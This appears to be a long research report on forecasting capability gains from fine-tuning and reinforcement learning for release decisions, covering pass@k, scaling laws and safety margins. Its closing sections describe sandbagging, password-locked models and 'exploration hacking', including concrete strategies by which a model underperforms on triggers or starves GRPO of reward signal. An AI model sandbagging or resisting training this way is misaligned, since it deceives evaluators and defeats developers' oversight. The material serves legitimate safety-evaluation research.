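Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, with 128 attempts per problem, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. In another experiment, training raised the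 share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. The trained models seemed to become more reliable on some problems while losing rare solutions to others.

One objection is that a model given many attempts can get answers right by luck. On a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing alone gives a pass@16 of 99%, so this method needs questions with open-ended answers. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers. Of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that the original model solved, 24 had at least one answer with sound reasoning. In coding, a model is very unlikely to pass every unit test by luck.

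Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. ProRL, a 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this training produced solution strategies beyond the original model's abilities.

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest why the two sides disagree. Most often, training raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues would expect. But on BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. The same training lowered pass@1024 on a 2024 mathematics competition. Large increases tended to come where the original model solved few problems even with many attempts. Cheng and colleagues say ProRL's results also fit this pattern.

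A higher pass@1024 still doesn't prove that the model learned something new. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions from both the original and trained models, then sorted the answers by solution strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. Those strategies may have been new, or just too rare to appear in 16 attempts. Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model, that changing how often a fixed set of strategies appears can either raise or lower pass@k. *Select and Improve* (2026) supports this account with a controlled experiment. Models that had learned only one way of reasoning plateaued at 50% to 60% on harder problems, while a model that had learned two ways improved by choosing the right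 one.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, offer another explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved during pre-training. After only 4 billion tokens, reinforcement learning could raise the pass rate on school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%, although some repeat runs at this early stage brought no improvement. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the saved copies raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When supervised fine-tuning on the same questions came first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening arises only after supervised fine-tuning.

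That conclusion is too strong. In their mathematics experiments, Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to pre-trained models, and the original models still overtook the trained ones. Some of the crossovers they found needed hundreds of attempts, whereas Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32. The evidence fits sharpening best for problems that a model already solves fairly often. For problems it almost never solves, the evidence doesn't show whether training adds an ability or amplifies a very rare one.

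### What the dispute means for an estimate

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce, repeated sampling from the original model sets an upper limit on the gain. The trained model cannot solve a problem that the original model never solves, so its pass@1 cannot exceed the original model's pass@k when k is very large. Yue and colleagues used pass@256 as a practical stand-in for this limit. After training with each of six algorithms, pass@1 was still more than 40 points below it. A developer who used pass@256 as a forecast would have greatly overestimated the result, though overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it.

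The bound also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. On BoxNet, the trained model's pass@1 was 9.9%, well below the original model's pass@1024 of 34%, but its own pass@1024 was 51%. An attacker writing code to break into a computer system may be able to test hundreds of versions with little effort, so the developer should compare the two models at the same large number of attempts. When each failure wastes weeks of laboratory work, pass@1 is more relevant.

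A score of zero in repeated sampling doesn't set a reliable limit on gains from reinforcement learning either, as Gemma-3-1B's improvement in Qu's toy experiment showed. This is partly because training can involve far more attempts than a test. Suppose a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts at a certain kind of problem. A test with 64 attempts at each of 50 such problems has a 73% chance of finding no successes. The training runs by Cheng and colleagues generated 8,192 attempts per step for 200 steps, or about 1.6 million. At the same success rate, a run of that size would produce about 160 successes for the algorithm to reward.

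*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning give no reward signal. It proposes using a curriculum, a planned order of training problems, to address this. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when the grader sees only the final outcome, any training method can, in the worst case, need exponentially many graded attempts to improve much on the original model. This worst-case proof doesn't show that a particular dangerous skill is out of reach.

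Attackers can also supplement reinforcement learning with worked solutions. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised pass@k at both small and large k. Qu's 300 worked examples had a similar effect on later reinforcement learning. The original model's pass@k therefore does not limit what an attacker can do with outside help, so a developer could fine-tune a copy on a small set of good solutions before sampling from it repeatedly.

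If reinforcement learning adds abilities, no test of the original model can bound the gain, and the developer has to train a copy, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The developer can then use the sigmoid to extrapolate from the trial to larger budgets, though the estimate depends on the recipe and the part of the curve seen so far. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities is still disputed for tasks where the model almost never succeeds, so developers should not treat a low pass@k as a substitute for a trial on the most dangerous tasks.

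### Cheaper predictors

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so several recent papers look for measurements that predict its outcome without a full run. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Model size was a poor predictor of the gain. On competition mathematics, their 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than their 1-billion-parameter model both before and after reinforcement learning, but it gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the smaller model's pre-training made its gain much larger. This suggests that a model's pre-training data may give developers a better warning of large gains than its size does. In chess, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that pre-training loss predicts performance after reinforcement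 learning.

A model's ordinary scores before reinforcement learning can be a misleading guide to its performance afterward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) tried to predict which of several versions of a model, each from a different supervised fine-tuning run, would be best after reinforcement learning. Loss on held-out examples and pass@k at large k both ranked the versions well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 when only the training settings varied. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different supervised training objectives and found that the one that gave Qwen3-1.7B-Base the best scores beforehand led to the worst result after reinforcement learning. Pass@k did not always preserve the ranking either. These predictors seem to work best when the candidates were made in similar ways, and a developer cannot assume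 that attackers will meet this condition. Even a correct ranking does not show how large the gain will be.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the trained model itself. Their method needs several copies of one model that have already gone through reinforcement learning, each for a different reward. For copy k, it calculates

φ_k(x, y) = log π_k(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

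where π_k and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained copy and the original model give to response y after prompt x. This is how much training changed the response's log-probability. The method then scores a small set of responses under the new reward and uses regression to find weights α_k that best reproduce those scores from the φ_k. To generate text, it adds Σα_kφ_k to the original model's log-probabilities, one token at a time. In theory, the combination is exact for whole responses if the new reward is a weighted sum of the old ones and each copy is already optimal for its own reward.

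When the new reward combined old ones, PoEM recovered most of the gain from actual training. For other rewards, it calculates a coverage score, the share of variation in the new reward that the regression explains on held-out responses. The language experiments mostly used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and many of the rewards measured simple properties such as readability and formality. A developer could use the method to preview mixtures of skills it has already trained. For a dangerous skill outside that set, a low coverage score would mean only that the developer needs to run a real trial.

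Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the related problem that scores near zero give too little information to fit a curve. They make the test easier by putting part of a correct solution in the prompt or letting a stronger model influence each token. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, so they fit one law to help and model size together, then set the help to zero to predict unaided accuracy. When the help came from a stronger model, a law fitted to models trained on at most a thousandth of a larger model's compute predicted that model's 25.9% score on school mathematics to within 3 points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low.

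This work forecasts the performance of larger models from smaller ones in the same family. It doesn't predict what reinforcement learning would add to a given model, and mentions that only as a possible future use. A developer could try giving hints at several points during a short trial, to detect progress on a task where the ordinary score is still zero. If the task were dangerous, the solutions needed for the hints would be hazardous too, so the developer would have to begin with a harmless substitute task.

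## Extrapolating from benchmark scores and past gains

A release decision usually depends on test scores, such as scores on virology questions or hacking exercises, but the curves for supervised fine-tuning predict loss. Researchers have studied how to predict scores from loss mainly for pre-training, because developers want to know how well a large model will do before they pay to train it. Most of the forecasting methods below therefore predict the results of pre-training. Developers could adapt some of them to fine-tuning, though few people have tested them there.

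### From compute to a test score

The usual method has two steps. The developer fits a scaling law that predicts loss from training compute, then fits a second curve that turns loss into a score. The second curve is often logistic:

Q = a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))) + b

Q is the share of questions the model gets right, and L is its loss. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, k is the curve's steepness, b is the score from guessing, and a is the maximum possible gain above b.

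The second step can magnify an error in the first. Suppose a is 1, b is 0 and k is 5, and the predicted loss equals L₀, which gives a forecast of 50%. If the true loss is 0.22 nats lower, the true score is 75%. An error of that size is realistic, since two curves that fitted the small runs equally well in the GPT-2 example above gave predictions 0.22 nats apart.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss and predict the score directly from compute:

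−log Q = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the score Q is first rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. Suppose one model scores 20% and another, trained with ten times the compute, scores 40%. Then −log Q has fallen from 1.61 to 0.92, or by 43%. Each further tenfold increase in compute cuts it by another 43%, so the next two scores are 59% and 74%.

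The Apple team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each method to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. In their comparison of methods, the direct law had an average relative error of 1.96%, while two versions of the two-step method had errors of 6.35% and 6.67%. (Predicting 51% when the true score is 50% is a relative error of 2%.) In a separate breakdown by benchmark, the direct law's average error was higher, at 4.7%, ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13.4% on a coding test.

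Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method therefore can't predict an ability that none of the smaller models has begun to show.

### Forecasting from the early part of a run

Averaging the loss over many tokens hides how it varies from token to token. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts every token moderately well and the other predicts most tokens very well but fails badly on a few.

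*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with a small neural network. Its inputs are a model's test scores so far and the probability the model gives to each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. After seeing the first 20% of a training run, the network predicted later scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The logistic curves had an advantage, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true later losses, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. The network also estimated its uncertainty well. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the later scores contained 77.6%.

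A version of the network given only past scores, not losses, still beat the logistic curves on nine of ten standard benchmarks. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on model families unlike those used for fitting as on familiar ones. A developer who uses a loss-to-score curve fitted to another company's models could therefore get badly wrong predictions.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, measure how well a model predicts an expert's written solution. They feed the solution to the model and record, at each token, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice, how uncertain it was, and similar statistics. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give high probability to the right next step when given the previous ones. The method resembles van Adrichem and colleagues' use of hints, but the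 model doesn't have to generate anything.

Patel and colleagues fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model's pre-training, then predicted its scores on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for predictions from compute. Their new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks, and its advantage came mostly from avoiding large errors. Its worst error was 6.9 points, while the other two methods each missed by about 13 points on at least one benchmark.

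### What carries over to fine-tuning

These results all concern pre-training, except for one further experiment by Patel and colleagues. Krajewski and colleagues warn that continued pre-training, instruction tuning and training on human preferences can change scores in ways that may require a different formula.

The main difficulty is that fine-tuning can change how loss relates to benchmark scores. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes research in which pre-training loss tracked capability across changes in model size, architecture and training settings, as long as the pre-training data stayed the same, but fine-tuning changes the data. A model fine-tuned on chemistry papers may get worse at predicting ordinary web text while its chemistry scores rise, and a curve fitted during pre-training would then predict a decline. Measuring loss on the chemistry task helps, but O'Neill and colleagues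 found that lower loss on a task reliably meant better performance only when the model, task and training method were fixed.

In their post-training experiment, Patel and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B-Think, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. They fitted curves to their expert-solution measures at early checkpoints and extrapolated to nearly twice the training compute. The average error was 3.8% of the range over which each measure had moved. The measures also tended to rise with test scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. But the researchers forecast only the measures, not the test scores, and the experiment covered only one model.

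A developer could still track these measures during a trial fine-tuning run to look for progress on a task where the score stays at zero. But if the trial trains on similar expert solutions, supervised fine-tuning directly raises the probability of such text, perhaps before the model can produce a working solution of its own. The developer would then have to check that the measures still predict real scores, at least on a harmless task.

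### Observational scaling laws

A forecaster can compare many finished models instead of following one model through training. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 publicly available pre-trained models from 21 families. They found that three numbers per model explained about 97% of the variation in the scores. The first number, roughly a model's general ability, explained nearly 80% by itself. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming.

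Their law has two parts:

log(Q / (1 − Q)) ≈ β·S + α

S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f

S is the list of three ability numbers, and Q is the score to be predicted on the new task. The constants β and α are specific to the task and are the same for every model. The constants θ_f and ν_f are specific to a model family f and describe how efficiently that family turns training compute C into ability. A forecaster who has a model's benchmark scores can calculate S from them and use only the first equation, so the method works even when a company keeps its training compute secret.

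Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict the effect of two techniques that they call post-training, though neither changes a model's weights. Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step, and the second technique takes the most common of five such answers. For each technique, they fitted one curve to scores without it and another to scores with it, and the gap between the curves is the predicted gain. On school mathematics, curves fitted to 47 weaker models accurately predicted the results of 30 stronger ones, and fitting them to only 12 well-chosen models worked nearly as well. The gain from chain-of-thought prompting grew faster with model ability than the gain from taking the most common answer.

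A developer could do the same with fine-tuning by training a dozen public models on the same data and fitting one curve to their scores before training and another to their scores after. Suppose the first curve is log(Q/(1 − Q)) = S − 2 and the second is log(Q/(1 − Q)) = 1.5S − 1.5, where S is now a single number for general ability.

| Ability S | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
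| 0 | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 4 | 88% | 99% | 11 |

In this example, fine-tuning that adds 6 points to a weak model's score adds 32 to a stronger model's. A developer who saw a 6-point gain on last year's model and expected the same from a new one could underestimate the gain by a factor of about five.

There is good evidence that observational laws extrapolate to newer models. Ruan and colleagues published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 models released since, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions held up on arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, tasks where earlier researchers had thought progress came in unpredictable jumps.

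Predictions are less reliable when they are fitted to few model families. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) predicted scores from training compute and prompt length, using a fit to versions of just two Llama-2 models. Many of their predictions for other models were within about 6 points of the actual score, but one small model, Gemma-2-2B, scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense questions.

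Observational laws are harder to apply when a developer has filtered dangerous biology out of the pre-training data, because they assume that general benchmark scores determine the score on the new task. The filtered model may have excellent general scores but almost no knowledge of the filtered subject, so the "before" curve would overestimate its score on that subject. The "after" curve could be wrong in either direction unless some of the public models were trained on similarly filtered data.

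### Predicting when an ability will appear

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Small models score no better than chance, and scores begin to climb only past some level of training. Researchers call this emergence. It is a problem for any method that extrapolates scores, because the scores show no trend until they begin to climb.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the climb begin earlier, in weaker models. The more examples they used, the earlier it began. They describe the score as

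score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the starting score, and A is how fast the score rises after the climb begins. E(D) is the loss at which it begins for a model fine-tuned on D examples. A model with a loss above E(D) stays at B. They model the shift as

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. To predict when a model will show the ability without fine-tuning, they reduce D to the handful of worked examples in an ordinary test prompt.

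They fitted this law using only checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on different amounts of data, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted starting point was within 0.1 nats of the true one. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the method could forecast. It worked up to 4.3 times the compute on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 3.9 times on school mathematics, but only about twice the compute on the other two benchmarks, which test common sense and grammar.

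Snell and colleagues wanted to predict future models, but the same law can help with a release decision. A developer could solve it for D to estimate how little data an attacker would need to make the ability appear. Suppose scores start to rise above chance at a loss of 1.9 with an ordinary prompt and at 2.1 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. A model with a loss of 2.0 would then score at chance on the ordinary test but above chance after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Snell and colleagues also found that models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss had similar scores after the same fine-tuning. A developer could therefore run many of the trials on small models or early checkpoints, provided they come from the same training data.

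There is less evidence for harder tasks. Snell and colleagues applied the law to a difficult coding benchmark that even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 almost always failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but no larger Llama 2 model existed to test the prediction. They also don't know why fine-tuning shifts the starting point. It may bring out a latent capability or speed up the learning of a new one. They warn that fine-tuning on one task may help less when the model has to combine many skills, as it would to run a long cyberattack.

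### How often scores follow a simple curve

The strongest evidence against forecasting scores this way is in Lourie, Hu and Cho's *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), which re-examined published results for 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the other 28 variously got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or were too noisy to read.

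Small differences between experiments could change the pattern. Lourie and colleagues compared two research projects that shared ten tasks and found clearly different trends on three of them. On a common-sense test, scores rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in the other. The projects differed in model architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a reading-comprehension test, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code.

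Krajewski and colleagues reply that scores are predictable when the developer keeps the data and training recipe fixed and predicts scores directly from compute. Their results support this for twelve popular benchmarks but don't show whether scores on the other 28 tasks would be predictable under the same controls. They also found that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task. When they trained on ordinary web text alone, scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

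Another reply is that irregular scores come from how researchers measure performance. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer can make gradual progress look sudden. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that choosing a better measure removes only some of the irregularity. Snell and colleagues still saw sudden improvement on two benchmarks when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers.

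Hu's team, which includes all three people who wrote the critical paper, accepts that no single formula fits every task. Their network learns the different patterns from past training runs. Its low error suggests that many irregular scores are predictable given enough examples of how scores behave, though there may be few such examples for a dangerous ability.

The 39% figure depends on which tasks and models the original researchers chose, so it is not the probability that a forecast for a particular test of a dangerous capability will succeed. In one of the two projects, a reading test showed no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues recommend checking each curve in the setting where it will be used. A developer can leave out its largest runs, predict them from the smaller ones, and discard the curve if the predictions are wrong. A sudden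 jump is the hardest pattern to catch this way, since every available run may fall before it. The fine-tuning method of Snell and colleagues is most useful for such jumps.

### Past gains as a yardstick

A developer with no usable curve can look at how much similar training improved earlier models. Gains on different tests aren't directly comparable, so *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is how many times more pre-training compute the original model would have needed to reach the same score.

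One of their conversions concerns a second model, called a verifier, that picks the best of many proposed answers to a mathematics problem. With a verifier trained to judge only final answers, the system scored 52%. Training the verifier on human judgements of every step added about 8 points. A larger model, pre-trained with roughly 200 times as much compute, scored 72% with the simpler verifier. Davidson and colleagues assume that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. A 200-fold increase added 20 points, so 8 points correspond to

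200^(8/20) ≈ 8

and the compute-equivalent gain is about 8.

The result depends heavily on how much the extra compute raised the larger model's score. If that score had risen by only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as a gain of 200^(8/10), or about 69; if it had risen by 40 points, the gain would have been about 3. A very high figure may therefore mean only that more pre-training does little to raise scores on that test. This straight-line method gave a gain of 1,700 on a set of hard mathematics problems for Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers. Davidson and colleagues consider that figure implausibly high. Where they could, they instead reported a lower bound from cases in which a small fine-tuned model beat a larger model.

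The table shows their estimates for enhancements that rely on fine-tuning. Costs are shares of the compute used for pre-training.

| Model or method | What the fine-tuning used | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Examples of using a calculator, search engine and other tools | More than 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; little or none on translation | 0.1% |
| WebGPT | Human demonstrations of web browsing | About 13 on answering questions | 0.01% |
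| Minerva | Scientific papers with the formulas intact | About 5 on science tests; more than 67 on hard mathematics | 10% |
| Orca | Explanations written by stronger models | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% |
| Self-made puzzles | Coding problems and checked solutions written by the model | More than 22 on coding | 0.04% |
| InstructGPT | Human demonstrations and ratings | More than 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% |

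All these figures come from other researchers' experiments, and inventors of a method tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Toolformer and Orca were also compared with models from other families, so some of their apparent gain may come from other differences between the models. A developer cannot estimate the combined effect of several methods just by multiplying their figures. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as methods accumulate, but they found too little data to say how quickly, or whether there is a ceiling.

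To turn a compute-equivalent gain into a predicted score, a developer needs its own curve of score against compute. In the direct-law example above, each tenfold increase in compute cut −log Q by 43%. On that curve, a model that now scores 40% would reach 54% with a gain of 5 and 64% with a gain of 20. This assumes that fine-tuning would help on the dangerous test about as much as it helped on the tests in the table, which is a guess. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* tries to extend the approach to gains that haven't happened yet, and describes much of its own work as guesswork.

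### Measured gains in agents

METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, measured gains directly instead of collecting them from other papers. It tested versions of GPT-4 as agents, using a program that let the model take actions, such as running commands, and respond to the results. The 195 tasks included coding, fixing servers, answering hard questions and a few simple hacking exercises.

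Running in the same basic agent program, the original pre-trained GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of tasks, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. This 25-point gain was about as large as the difference between agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools, and a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings to choose among eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38%, an increase too small to be statistically significant.

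METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once a competent developer has trained the model to act as one. If so, most of the danger comes from testing the model before that training. A developer that tested only the pre-trained model would have seen a score of 5%, though its own ordinary post-training was enough to raise it to 30%. The difference between the two versions matters for open weights because developers often also publish the pre-trained one, and an attacker can start from whichever is more useful.

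However, the 8-point gain is weak evidence about how much an attacker could add. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface, which allowed supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning, and it didn't use human demonstrations to fine-tune the model that chose the actions. It also notes that dangerous abilities might be further from the tasks OpenAI had already optimised the model for, which could leave more room for easy improvement. The 25-point gain, by contrast, may be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained model, and better ones would have raised its score and narrowed the gap.

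### From past gains to safety margins

METR used these measurements to support a safety margin, which means acting before a model becomes dangerously capable. The margin has to cover improvements made after the test by the developer or by someone who has obtained the weights. Davidson and colleagues recommend the same thing and call it a "safety buffer".

Suppose that a score of 50% on some test would be dangerous, and that the developer expects later fine-tuning to be worth five times the pre-training compute. On the curve from the earlier example, a model that now scores 36% would reach 50% after such a gain, so the developer should act at 36%. If it allows for a twentyfold gain, it should act at 24%. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains above fivefold, and many were above twentyfold, so a developer has reason to consider both thresholds.

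A developer can also build the margin into the scoring. Davidson and colleagues cite rules that Anthropic published in 2023 and may have changed since. Under those rules, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it called for stronger protection if it passed at least half of the tasks. A low pass mark works well when later reinforcement learning only makes the model better at what it could already do, but it gives much less protection when training adds new knowledge. A model that has never read about a dangerous procedure may fail every attempt and still learn the procedure from a few hundred documents.

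Davidson and colleagues add that a developer may need less margin if it monitors how customers use and modify its model and can intervene when someone makes the model more dangerous. Publishing the weights removes that option, so an open-weight model needs the full margin. METR's and Davidson and colleagues' figures come from models released in 2023 or earlier, and both could understate what newer training methods can add.

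The right margin also depends on what the developer has already tried. If experts have just fine-tuned the model on the dangerous task, its score already includes part of the gain in the table, so adding the full gain would count that part twice. For an untouched pre-trained model, adding only METR's 8 points would leave out most of the gain.

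## Experiments on whether fine-tuning reveals hidden capabilities

A model's score on a dangerous task may understate its ability, even after experts have fine-tuned it on that task. Researchers can't measure the shortfall in an ordinary model because they don't know its true ability, so they hide an ability themselves. They train a model to answer well only when the prompt contains a password, then test how much of the ability others can recover without the password.

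These experiments mainly concern sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Unlike a refusal, sandbagging looks like ordinary failure. A developer could train a model to sandbag to get past an audit, or a model could learn to do it during training without anyone intending it. Either way, the test score would be too low, and so would any forecast based on it.

### How a password lock works

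The standard design comes from Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on prompts containing a password, paired with good answers, and similar prompts without it, paired with answers from a much weaker model, usually Pythia-1B. The locked models then performed like strong models with the password and like weak ones without it. The tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions.

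The score with the password is the known right answer. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success as the share of the gap that a method closes:

R = (score after the attempt − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 65% with the password, and 56% after someone fine-tunes it without the password, R is (56 − 20)/(65 − 20), or 80%.

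### Recovery from a few demonstrations

On tasks with long answers, Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a single good demonstration, repeated many times. One worked solution cannot teach a model competition mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. Recovering performance on MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise.

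The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below their own results with the password, however many demonstrations they received. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On explaining bugs, even training on correct reference answers left a large gap. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had been trained to imitate closed almost all of it, so the reference answers were probably hard for the locked model to copy.

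Demonstrations of one task could also unlock related tasks. Training on one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, and for a model locked on both code and mathematics, training on either subject helped with both. This often worked even when each area had its own password. However, demonstrations from an area that the team had never locked did little. A developer who has no demonstrations of a dangerous task and trains instead on a harmless one that the model already does well could therefore miss the hidden ability.

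### Recovery by reinforcement learning

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without demonstrations, using only a grader that marked answers right or wrong. One method was expert iteration. In each of 50 rounds, the model produced 640 answers and the team fine-tuned it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining bugs.

Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B and so produced few correct solutions to reinforce. When the team trained a model to output random tokens without the password, reinforcement learning recovered nothing. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because the trainer supplies the good answers.

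The earlier estimate of how many rare successes a long training run would find assumed that the model was performing as well as it could. A model that avoids good answers can succeed far less often than its ability would suggest.

### Models trained to resist reinforcement learning

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose what to try during reinforcement learning in order to control what the training teaches them. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform in particular ways that exploit reinforcement learning's dependence on what the model tries, then attempted to recover the abilities. Some versions underperformed when the prompt contained a trigger, such as the name of a software package for safety tests.

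| Task and lock | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing fast processor code; instruction in the prompt | Full recovery within 100 steps | Not reported |
| Writing fast processor code; trained lock | Well below full ability for over 500 steps | Not reported |
| Biology questions; give any wrong answer | Rose from 25% to over 50% | Not reported |
| Biology questions; pick the shortest option | No gain | Not reported |
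| General coding; weak lock with a trigger | Two to three times the locked score | Full recovery in about 80 steps |
| General coding; strong lock with a trigger | Little gain | Full recovery in about 100 steps |
| Biology with a search tool; lock with a trigger | Accuracy fell | From 80% to 98% in 10 steps |

The two biology strategies differ because of the training algorithm, GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A model that always picks the shortest option gives the same answer every time, so no attempt beats the average and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. A model that picks wrong answers at random varies more and sometimes gives the right one by accident, which GRPO can then reinforce. Training was harder to resist on coding tasks because attempts passed different numbers of unit tests, so GRPO could reinforce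 even slightly better ones.

The biology experiment with a search tool matters most for release decisions, because Jang and colleagues modelled it on OpenAI's trial fine-tuning of gpt-oss. When the trigger was present, the locked model made vague searches, such as "biology studies" instead of the name of a virus. Reinforcement learning made it search more often, but its answers got worse. Without the trigger, the same training improved its answers. A developer who saw only the results with the trigger might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

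Supervised fine-tuning removed the locks quickly. The biology run used 2,560 examples of good tool use, and the coding run used quality-filtered solutions from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. So demonstrations from a weaker model can be enough if someone can filter out the bad ones. For a task that no available person or model can do well, there may be no good demonstrations to train on.

The team tried only GRPO and one model family, so another algorithm or a longer run might have broken the locks. An attacker who obtained the weights could also look for the trigger, or combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this combination often recovered a high score in fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone.

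### Prompting, steering and harder locks

Developers would prefer a method that doesn't require training the model. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) used password-locked models to compare several methods, including worked examples in the prompt, training against refusals, and supervised fine-tuning on the task. According to Jang and colleagues, fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

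Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit breaking to make a harder lock. Circuit breaking retrains a model to push its internal activations away from their normal values. Tan and colleagues report that steering, which shifts a model's activations in a chosen direction while it runs, largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

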